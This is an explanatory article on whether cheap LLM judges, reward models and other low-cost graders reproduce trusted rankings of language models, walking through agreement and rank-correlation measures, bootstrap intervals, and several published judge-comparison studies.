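# How reliable are cheap, approximate graders in evaluating language models?

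## What is a cheap grader, and what does it stand in for?

Evaluating a language model means giving it a set of questions or tasks, grading its answers and adding up the grades. Developers use the totals to choose which version to release, customers to choose which product to buy, and researchers to publish rankings. Grading is often the expensive part. Comparing twenty models on five hundred questions produces ten thousand answers, and a person needs minutes to check the facts in each one properly. Evaluators therefore look for cheaper methods, such as having a small language model read the answers, using a script to search them for the right string, or using only a sample of the questions.

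The model or agent under evaluation is the *system*, and one question or task is an *item*. A *grader* is anything that turns a system's output into a score or a verdict, and a grader that is itself a language model is a *judge*. The *reference* is the fuller or more trusted evaluation that the cheap grader replaces. Evaluators want the cheap grader to give them roughly the ranking and the decision that the reference would have given. It can make many mistakes on individual items and still rank the systems correctly if those mistakes affect all the systems alike.

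Judges became common in 2023. Most benchmarks before then asked for short answers that a program could check, which left out the open-ended replies people want from a chatbot. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) collected human verdicts on such replies by letting visitors to its website put a question to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer. Its first ranking covered nine systems and used 4,700 votes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could stand in for the voters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six systems, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the people themselves. The paper's headline figure of "over 80% agreement"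 did much to popularize the method.

Both figures exclude ties. With ties included, they drop to 66% and 63% on the first turn, where random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two systems' win rates, from 70% when the gap was small to nearly 100% when it was large. The six systems ranged from GPT-4 down to the original LLaMA-13B, so many of the comparisons were easy to judge.

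### One evaluation from start to finish

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses 4,000 "battles" among nine systems from a public release of Chatbot Arena data. Each battle consists of a user's request, the replies of two anonymous systems and the user's vote, so the outputs already existed. A judge read the request and the two replies, without the systems' names, and answered A, B or tie. It then read them again with the replies in the opposite order. If both readings picked the same system, that system won the battle; otherwise, the battle counted as a tie.

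A win scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Averaging these scores over all battles between two systems gave the pair's win rate. A statistical model turned the win rates into one strength score per system, and sorting the systems by that score gave the ranking. The same calculation on the users' votes for the same battles gave the reference.

People who act on such a ranking usually want to know only whether system X is better than system Y. Han and Kim accepted such a conclusion only when the win rate was more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. With 120 battles, about the average for a pair in their data, and no ties, that requires a win rate of roughly 59%. The decision to release X, buy it, or send it on to more expensive testing comes after that, and any earlier errors carry over into it.

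Han and Kim called each judge 10,000 times. Judging 4,000 battles in both orders took 8,000 calls. Repeating 500 of those battles twice more in both orders, to see whether the judge gave the same answer again, took another 2,000.

### Pointwise and pairwise grading

Han and Kim's judges graded pairwise, choosing the better of two outputs. A pointwise grader scores one output at a time, say from 1 to 10, or as correct or incorrect. Zheng and colleagues described the drawbacks of both methods early on. Pairwise grading scales badly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Pointwise grading can miss small differences between two outputs, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

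Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, give formulas for the number of verdicts each format needs. For *m* items and *n* systems, pointwise grading needs *mn* verdicts, and pairwise grading in both orders needs *mn*(*n* − 1). With 500 items and 20 systems, that is 10,000 and 190,000 verdicts. Evaluators commonly compare every system with only one fixed opponent, which brings the pairwise count back near the pointwise one. Gao and colleagues also gave both formats the same number of judge calls and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Strong judges did slightly better with pointwise grading, but weaker judges did considerably better with pairwise grading, which matters here because cheap judges tend to be weaker.

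Pairwise verdicts need a further step before they become a ranking, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength *x* and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_A - x_B)}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two systems' strengths. If A and B are equally strong, each wins half the time, and if A leads by 1.1, it wins 75% of the time. To fit the model, a program fixes one system's strength at zero and searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model puts A 2.2 ahead of C and predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if the two have never been compared.

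That last prediction is also the model's weak point because it assumes transitivity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists both transitivity and unbiased sampling of comparisons among the assumptions behind Arena's scores. A model that gives each system a single number cannot represent a system that does unusually well against one particular rival.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the idea to Zermelo in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it underlies the Elo ratings used in chess. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry strengths because they suit statistical estimation better. Running Elo updates also depend on the order in which the verdicts arrive. When every system meets every other equally often, counting wins works about as well, and Gao and colleagues got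 mostly the same rankings from both methods. The model is most useful when systems have faced different opponents, as they have on Arena.

### Where evaluators save

Some ways of reducing the cost of grading replace the grader. The smallest change is to use a smaller or faster judge, and three of Han and Kim's five judges were low-cost models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). A bigger change is to use a reward model, which is trained on human choices to output a single number for a reply, with no written reasoning. Arena, the organisation behind the site today, uses one in its AutoEval scores to rank a new system in under an hour instead of days. The reward model scores each reply separately, a formula turns the difference between two scores into a fractional vote, and the votes then enter the same ranking procedure as human ones. A pointwise grader can therefore produce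 pairwise verdicts.

String matching is cheaper still. It works when an item has one right answer with few ways to write it. With free text, the score also depends on how the answer is written, so *SanSi* (2026), which presents a question-answering model, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to compare each answer with the answer key. Turning the items into multiple-choice questions also keeps grading mechanical, but it changes the test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice grading with a rule-based checker on hard problems from the MATH benchmark. Agreement was only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Of the multiple-choice errors, 85% were false passes, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it could not solve without seeing the options.

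An evaluator can also save money by keeping the same grader and collecting fewer verdicts. They can grade only a sample of the items, run each system once per item even though its output varies between runs, or show each pair of answers in only one order. The evaluation software in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose the number of items, a cheaper single pass, and the judge. Showing each pair in both orders helps because a judge's verdict can depend on the order. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%, though both models are old and the test was hard. Randomizing the order of each pair removes most of the harm to the average at no extra cost, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

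The two groups of savings introduce different kinds of error. Scoring a random sample of items makes the score noisier but doesn't change its expected value, and the evaluator can calculate the noise. Using a different grader changes the expected value, and collecting more of its verdicts doesn't correct that. Anthropic's guide for developers advises them to "prioritize volume over quality", meaning to grade many items automatically rather than a few by hand. That is good advice if noise is the main problem, but if the automated grader favours one of the systems, adding items makes the result look more certain without removing the bias.

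### What the cheap grader stands in for

"The grader agrees with the reference 90% of the time" is hard to interpret until one knows what the reference was.

For items that have an answer key, the key is the firmest reference, and a grader that agrees with it is correct as long as the key is right. A grader that can see the key also doesn't need to be as capable. In Chandak and colleagues' MATH experiment, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters that could see the right answer reached a π of 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. Comparing an answer with a known solution is evidently much easier than working out whether it is right, so a cheap judge's result on one task is little evidence of how it would do on the other.

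Expert labels are the usual reference when there is no answer key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls human grading the gold standard and recommends it for calibrating judges, but experts don't always agree. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check 160 Arena battles, spending three to five minutes on each, and two experts agreed in 79% to 90% of cases. Most disagreements were over requests with no single right answer. A judge that agrees with one expert 85% of the time on such items may have little room to improve.

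Crowd votes record the preferences of whoever chose to vote. On the same 160 battles, Arena users agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and Chiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall mostly to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Lushtaku and colleagues labelled 200 instructions from Arena-type data themselves and reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.2. A single vote is therefore a poor test of a grader's verdict. Han and Kim acknowledge that if a user picked the reply most readers would think worse, every competent judge will disagree with the reference, and the data cannot show whether the user or the judges were wrong. Much of this noise cancels out across a hundred votes on the same two systems, so crowd votes are a better reference for comparing systems than for judging individual items.

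The last kind of reference is a stronger judge. An evaluator can collect as many verdicts from it as the budget allows, but agreement shows only that the cheap grader can replace the stronger judge, and both may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of grader. On a sample of items where one decision model was confident and wrong, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. An evaluator who used those judges as the reference would have counted nearly all of these errors as correct.

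### An error model for pass/fail grading

When a grader only passes or fails outputs, two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of truly good outputs that it passes. *Specificity*, c, is the share of truly bad ones that it fails. Let a be the system's true accuracy. Passes then come from two sources, the good outputs that the grader recognises and the bad ones that slip through:

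$$\text{expected score} = a s + (1-a)(1-c) = J a + (1-c)$$

Here J = s + c − 1 is Youden's J, the grader's pass rate on good outputs minus its pass rate on bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot tell good outputs from bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) both build on this equation.

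Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which gives a J of 0.6. Suppose it grades two systems on 1,000 items each:

| | Truly good outputs | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 600 | 540 | 120 | 66% |
| System B | 800 | 720 | 60 | 78% |

The judge scores system A six points too high and system B two points too low. Wrongly passed and wrongly failed outputs balance at a true accuracy of 75%, so the judge overestimates systems below that level and underestimates those above it. B still scores higher, but the measured gap is 12 points, which is the true gap of 20 times J. Because the gap is smaller and the sampling noise has hardly changed, the evaluator needs nearly three times as many items as with a perfect grader to separate A from B with the same confidence, which reduces the saving.

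Fiedler points out that the same equation covers pairwise win rates, where *a* is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given system. "Truly good" always means good according to the reference. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have a rule for settling disputes. If the reference is instead single crowd votes, even a flawless judge would have measured sensitivity and specificity well below 1.

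B kept its lead in the example because the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. When these rates are equal, any J above zero preserves the order of the expected scores, even if the scores themselves are far off. The equation does not guarantee that they are equal. A judge that accepts one system's mistakes more often than another's has a different line for each system, so the worse system can get the higher expected score.

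## How is the agreement between two rankings measured?

Evaluators test a cheap grader by comparing its results with those of the reference. They can use several measures, which often lead to different conclusions about the same grader. An invented example shows why.

Six systems, A to F, each answer the same 100 items. The reference marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and a system's score is its number of passes. Two cheap graders then grade the same 600 answers. The first, Top-swap, swaps the scores of A and B, and the second, Bottom-swap, swaps those of E and F.

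| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | 77 | 72 | 64 | 57 | 40 |
| Top-swap | 77 | 80 | 72 | 64 | 57 | 40 |
| Bottom-swap | 80 | 77 | 72 | 64 | 40 | 57 |

A grader can give a model the same score as the reference does while judging individual answers differently. If a grader wrongly passes eight of C's answers and wrongly fails eight others, C still scores 72. Suppose each grader differs from the reference on 90 of the 600 answers.

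### Agreement on single items

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the reference agree, here 510 out of 600, or 85%. It depends heavily on how often answers pass. A grader that passed every answer without reading it would reach 65% agreement on this test, and 90% on an easier test where the reference passes 90% of answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

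Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders kept their pass rates but gave verdicts independently. Both graders in the example pass 65% of answers, as the reference does, so *p*ₑ is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 and kappa is 0.67. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of zero on either test.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, had three judges check the same responses from 14 models against yes/no criteria. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 94.5% of the criteria. But about 90% of the criteria passed under every judge, so chance agreement was about 85% and kappa was only 0.53–0.64. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on agents' tool calls, the specialised judge Prometheus-2 matched the other judges' verdicts 42–52% of the time, but kappa was 0.01–0.07,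 barely better than chance.

Raw agreement and kappa are useful for decisions about single outputs, such as whether to discard an answer because the grader failed it. They don't distinguish Top-swap from Bottom-swap, since both have 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.67.

### Correlation between scores and between ranks

Pearson's correlation compares the systems' scores. With *x* for the reference's scores and *y* for the grader's,

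$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \; \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 for Top-swap and 0.74 for Bottom-swap, because A and B are 3 points apart while E and F are 17 apart. Pearson suits an evaluator who wants to know how far apart systems are. It does not detect a uniform shift, so a grader that added seven points to every score would still get a correlation of 1. In *ComplexIF*, the average pass rate ranged from 61% under the strictest judge to 68% under the most lenient, and an evaluator who requires a minimum score for release should check that difference directly.

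Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* the number of systems. Both graders get 0.94. Because the formula squares the differences, one large misplacement costs more than several small ones. If a grader drops A from first place to fourth, ρ falls to 0.66. If it instead swaps A with B, C with D and E with F, ρ is 0.83, although three pairs come out reversed in both cases. Spearman therefore informs decisions in which a small slip in rank does little harm and a large one does a lot.

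Machine translation researchers have argued over these measures for nearly two decades. According to *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), the field's annual WMT evaluation first used Spearman, then switched to Pearson in 2014 because Spearman heavily penalised graders for reordering systems with almost equal scores.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems and asks whether the two rankings order it alike. With *C* pairs ordered alike and *D* reversed,

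$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six systems form 15 pairs, and each of the two graders reverses one pair, so both have a tau of (14 − 1)/15 = 13/15, or about 0.87. When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) explains. Han and Kim report taus of 0.889 and 0.667 for different judges. Their nine systems form 36 pairs, so 0.889 means two pairs were reversed and 0.667 means six were.

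This use of tau is older than language-model judges. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* compared an automatic grader's ranking of 41 systems with the official ranking from a 1999 contest, for which three people had judged each question. Tau between the two rankings was 0.920, meaning 4% of pairs were reversed. For comparison, rankings based on one human judge per question instead of three had an average tau of 0.956 with the official ranking, or about 2% of pairs reversed.

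Pairwise ordering accuracy is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is 14/15, or 93%, for both graders. Without ties it equals (1 + τ)/2, so it carries the same information as tau but usually gives a higher number. Researchers most often want to know how likely the reference is to rank X above Y when the grader does, and pairwise accuracy measures this directly.

Both measures treat all reversals as equally bad. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed a soft version that takes account of confidence. For each pair it uses a p-value, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and 0.5 if the data cannot separate the two. The pair then earns a credit of

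$$1 - |p_{\text{reference}} - p_{\text{grader}}|$$

and the measure is the average over all pairs. A 3-point lead on 100 items gives a p of about 0.3 if the two systems' results are independent. Top-swap turns that into 0.7, so the pair A–B still earns 0.6. Bottom-swap reverses a 17-point gap, about which both it and the reference are confident, and earns almost nothing for E–F. The soft version also separates graders that the ordinary one cannot. In one WMT test with 14 translation systems, the 21 automatic graders shared just 11 different pairwise accuracies, while soft accuracy gave each its own value. WMT adopted it in 2024.

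### Ties

A tied pair counts neither for nor against a grader in the formula for tau, but it stays in the denominator, so tau can no longer reach 1. The adjusted form, tau-b, shrinks the denominator. In the notation of *Don't Pass@k* (2025), *n*₀ is the number of all pairs, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers tied in each ranking:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

A grader that gave A and B the same score and ordered every other pair correctly would have a plain tau of 14/15, or 0.93, and a tau-b of 14/√(15 × 14), or 0.97.

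Tau-b still gives no credit for a tie that also appears in the reference ranking. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates this with six outputs that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader finds the four-way tie but swaps the last two outputs, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another orders all the untied pairs correctly but gives every output a different score, so it gets the six tied pairs wrong. Their tau-b values are 0.78 and 0.77. If a matching tie counts as correct, pairwise accuracy is 0.93 for the first grader and 0.60 for the second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this tie-aware accuracy for judges, calculated for each prompt and then averaged over prompts.

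Average scores of whole systems rarely tie, so ties are mostly a problem when scoring single outputs. Language-model judges produce many ties there because they use only a few distinct scores. In *Ties Matter*, a GPT-4 grader tied 47–70% of the pairs of translations it scored, compared with about 1% or less for two graders trained to output a continuous score. *Ties Matter* also shows that ties can inflate a grader's correlation. If a grader gives every output for an item the same score, tau is undefined and evaluators drop the item from the average. Rounding one grader's scores into a few coarse steps removed the hard items in this way and raised its correlation by a wide margin.

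### The top of the ranking

An evaluator who wants to release or buy one system needs to know whether the grader ranks the best one first. Top-choice agreement records this as yes or no. The result is yes for Bottom-swap, which ranks A first, and no for Top-swap, which ranks B first. Each comparison gives one yes or no, so a rate requires many comparisons, for instance over different tasks or sets of candidates. Top-choice agreement also doesn't show how much worse a wrong choice is, which *recovery* measures. Top-swap's choice, for example, is only three points worse than the best.

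For a shortlist, the relevant measure is top-*k* overlap, the share of the reference's best *k* systems that are also among the grader's best *k*. Both graders get 100% for a shortlist of two, since Top-swap ranks A and B in the wrong order but includes both. For a shortlist of five, Bottom-swap gets 80%, because it includes F instead of E.

Some measures cover the whole ranking but give more weight to the top. One is AP correlation, which goes down the grader's ranking from second place to last:

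$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

*C*(*i*) is the number of systems above place *i* that the reference also ranks above the system in that place. An error in second place makes the only comparison there wrong, while an error in sixth place makes one of five wrong. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a study of low-cost ways to rank search systems, reports AP correlation beside the usual measures because the best systems usually matter most.

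| Measure | Top-swap | Bottom-swap | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% | Accept or reject one output |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 | The same, corrected for chance |
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.74 | Judge how far apart systems are |
| Spearman | 0.94 | 0.94 | Place systems roughly right |
| Kendall's tau | 0.87 | 0.87 | Order any two systems |
| Pairwise accuracy | 93% | 93% | Order any two systems |
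| AP correlation | 0.60 | 0.92 | Rank the leaders |
| Top-choice agreement | no | yes | Pick one winner |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 100% | Draw up a shortlist of two |
| Top-5 overlap | 100% | 80% | Eliminate the weakest |

Some papers use much looser criteria. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) count the share of models whose rank shifts by no more than 5%. With 200 models, a model can move ten places and its rank still counts as preserved.

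### Why weak agreement on items can give a good ranking

System-level agreement takes each system's average first and compares the averages. Item-level agreement compares the verdicts one by one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, write the two forms as

$$r_{\text{system}} = \text{corr}_i\left(\bar x_i, \bar y_i\right) \qquad r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{corr}_i\left(x_{ij}, y_{ij}\right)$$

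where *x*ᵢⱼ and *y*ᵢⱼ are the two scores of system *i* on item *j*, a bar marks a system's average over the *m* items, and the correlation runs over systems.

Random errors largely cancel when verdicts are averaged. Suppose that the reference prefers X to Y on 60% of items, and that a poor judge flips each verdict with 30% probability. The judge's kappa with the reference is only 0.39, but it still prefers X on average, on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of items. It puts X ahead about 80% of the time on 100 items, and about 99% of the time on 1,000 items.

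The *ComplexIF* judges show the same pattern. Their kappas were 0.53–0.64, and the Spearman correlations between their rankings of the 14 models were 0.97–0.98. In *ProactBench* (2026), three judges had pairwise kappas of 0.35–0.46 and Spearman correlations of 0.64–0.89. Both results compare judges with each other, not with people.

The errors cancel only if they are unrelated to which system wrote the answer. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) criticizes item-level tests of judges because they don't account for which system produced each response, and so miss the errors that affect the ranking.

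### The choice of systems

A rank correlation depends on which systems are ranked as well as on the grader. If we add ten much weaker systems to the example and Top-swap ranks them all correctly, only one of the 120 pairs is reversed. Tau rises from 0.87 to 0.98, although Top-swap still ranks the wrong system first. If we instead remove E and F from the original six, tau falls to 0.67.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) shows this effect in a re-examination of a judge that ranked 75 search systems. The ranking's tau with the one from human assessors was 0.89, but 0.84 without the bottom 15 systems. Pearson is even more fragile, since one very bad system can largely determine it. For English–Kazakh translation, Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between human ratings and BLEU, a score based on word overlap. It dropped to 0.58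 when they left out two outliers among the 11 systems. For English–German, leaving out two outliers reduced another automatic grader's correlation from 0.92 to −0.01, which means it showed no agreement with people on the remaining systems.

Developers mostly compare systems of similar quality, so Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated tau using only pairs with close scores. BERTScore, which measures how similar a summary is to a human-written one, had a tau of 0.77 with human ratings over all pairs of 16 systems, but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. For ROUGE, an older word-overlap score, tau was 0.08 on one dataset and 0 on another for pairs less than half a point apart, about the improvement that papers typically reported. Few pairs were that close, and both metrics are older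 and cruder than today's judges, but the reason for checking close pairs separately applies to any grader. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, apply it to language-model judges, testing them on systems closer in capability.

Agreement is also harder to interpret when few systems are ranked. With four systems, a grader that ranked at random would reproduce the reference's order once in 24 tries. In one German–English comparison, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for the top four, which included three of the same systems. Even with nine systems, tau alone could not show whether any of Han and Kim's judges was biased, because each judge's tau was within the range expected if its disagreements with the voters were random.

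### Putting an interval on the result

A tau without an interval can therefore mislead, and the usual way to get one is the bootstrap. It treats the existing data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

1. Arrange the grader's scores in a table with one row per system and one column per item, and do the same for the reference.
2. Draw as many items as there are columns, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both tables.
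3. Draw the systems in the same way.
4. Average each system's scores, recalculate tau-b and record it.
5. Repeat a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the recorded values is the interval.

Step 3 is optional. It extends the interval from these particular systems on new items to new systems of the same kind, which an evaluator needs before using the grader on future models. In a 2021 paper, Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared resampling systems, items, or both by calculating a 95% interval from half of the systems and items and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other half. On a dataset of 25 summarization systems, the interval contained that correlation 94% of the time when both were resampled, 80% when only systems were, and 68% when only items were.

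Properly computed confidence intervals for tau tend to be wide. For one variant of ROUGE, tested on 16 systems and 100 documents, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE might therefore reverse the human ordering of fewer than a tenth of the system pairs, or of more than half. A cheap grader can help narrow the interval because it can score the entire test set, even if people have labelled only a small part of it. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth scored the entire test set in 2022, the intervals became 51% narrower on one dataset and 16% narrower on another.

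The reference is noisy too, which lowers the highest tau that a grader can be expected to reach. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that even a grader that scored every system at its true quality would not correlate perfectly with a finite set of human labels. In the six-system example, if A's true lead over B is three points, the reference grader would still put B ahead on about three in ten fresh sets of 100 items. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this ceiling by comparing the reference ranking with rankings from random subsamples of the reference data. In the 2022 summarization study, the tau between human rankings from two random draws of 100 documents was only about 0.8 to 0.85. A cheap grader with a tau of 0.8 against such labels may therefore be about as good as the labels can show.

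## How closely do cheap judges reproduce a trusted ranking?

Published correlations between a cheap judge's ranking and a trusted one range from below 0.2 to above 0.98. The correlation depends on the trusted ranking, the systems being ranked and the kinds of question as well as the judge's quality, and all of these vary across the published results.

### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim had five judges read the same replies as the voters. They fixed the prompt, hypotheses and analysis code before collecting the verdicts they report, and kept only battles in which the user had picked a winner. Their main hypothesis was the common belief that judges often disagree with people about single answers but still rank systems much as people do. To support it, they required a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so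 the hypothesis failed.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The last three columns cover the 23 pairs of systems (out of 33) on which the voters had a statistically significant preference. A judge is undecided on a pair if its own win rate is not significantly different from one half.

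The kappas make the judges look worse than they are. None of these voters had answered "tie", but the judges could. In 12% to 22% of battles, a judge either answered "tie" or changed its verdict when the replies swapped places, and every such case counts as a disagreement. The taus don't have this problem, and they vary much more. Luna reversed 15 of the 36 possible pairs, which is not far from the number expected from a random order.

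Han and Kim registered six judges but dropped one after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They give a logistical reason for dropping it. The hypothesis would have failed even with the sixth judge, because a perfect tau for that judge would have raised the median only to 0.78.

The two judges closest to the voters, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, were both cheap, and Haiku dates from October 2025. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are newer, larger and more expensive, but they did worse on every measure. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than a casual voter does, but their data don't test this. Opus and Sonnet also rated systems from their own provider higher than voters did. Closer agreement with voters reflects shared preferences and doesn't show which judges were right about the answers. Luna's poor result is harder to interpret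 because Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning. Another setting might have given Luna a very different tau.

To find out how many verdicts a judge needs, Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs in which voters preferred one system by at least 60% to 40%. They looked for the smallest size at which 95% of the samples gave the same winner as the full set of human votes. Twenty-five human votes were enough for 15 pairs, and the other eight needed 50 or 100. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs. A judge's verdicts are less noisy because it applies roughly the same standard to every battle, whereas each human vote comes from a different person.

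The other judges did not become reliable with more data. Sonnet never reached the 95% mark on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's verdicts favored the other system or were split almost evenly, and another hundred verdicts would only have measured that more precisely. All the judging in the study cost about $157, so using a cheap but badly matched judge saves very little. The money would be better spent on a small set of human labels for choosing the judge.

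### When two judges agree

An evaluator who has no human votes can repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim expected conclusions that two judges agree on to match those of human voters more often than one judge's conclusions do. For the three low-cost judges, the average share of correct conclusions rose from 80% to 90%.

Requiring two judges to agree helped only when one of them was Luna. Having Haiku or Flash-Lite confirm Luna's conclusions removed six of its seven errors, but the two judges agreed on only 8 of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite were wrong about the same pair, so checking one against the other did not catch the error. A second judge can expose a bad first judge, but an evaluator without votes can't tell whether two judges agree because they are right or because they have the same preferences.

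The same problem appears in single battles. All three low-cost judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each of them picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%. Single votes can't show whether the judges or the voters caused the excess, but Han and Kim give some reason to suspect the voters. A strong bias shared by the judges should also affect the averages, yet the three shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges read 1,460 battles. Even when all twelve picked the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

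### A reward model trained on votes

Arena reports a far higher correlation for AutoEval, the reward model it uses in place of voters when a new system appears. To test it, Arena trained AutoEval on votes up to the end of April 2026 and then used it to score systems released after that date. These scores had a "ranking correlation" above 0.98 with the scores the systems later received from live votes.

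Arena doesn't specify which correlation coefficient it used, and the choice affects how many pairs of systems a value of 0.98 implies are reversed. The comparison covered more than 40 systems, and 40 systems form 780 pairs. A Kendall's tau of 0.98 would mean about eight reversed pairs, while a Spearman correlation of 0.98 usually goes with a tau of about 0.88, or nearly fifty reversed pairs.

Arena also reports that AutoEval picked the better of two systems more than 90% of the time when their live scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. On Arena's Elo-style scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of votes. Han and Kim's samples could detect a win rate of roughly 59%, or a lead of about 63 points, so by that standard AutoEval separates systems that are very close together. Arena considers systems within 5 points of each other indistinguishable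 even with live votes.

AutoEval's result is so much better than Han and Kim's partly because AutoEval learned from millions of votes by the same public that later supplied the reference ranking. If Arena's voters like long answers or a cheerful tone, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, which brings its ranking closer to theirs. Han and Kim's judges had only a short instruction to choose the reply that better served the user's request. Arena found that its reward model predicted human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did. This helps anyone who wants to predict how Arena's voters will vote, but it isn't evidence that the model could rank medical assistants for a hospital. Arena has to keep retraining the model even for its own site, because voters' expectations change and the differences between new systems get subtler.

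AutoEval also replaces only some of the human votes. Its reward model compares the new system's replies with those of systems already on the site, whose strengths are estimated from human votes. AutoEval therefore adds each new system to a ranking that people have already established, whereas Han and Kim's judges had to produce the whole ranking.

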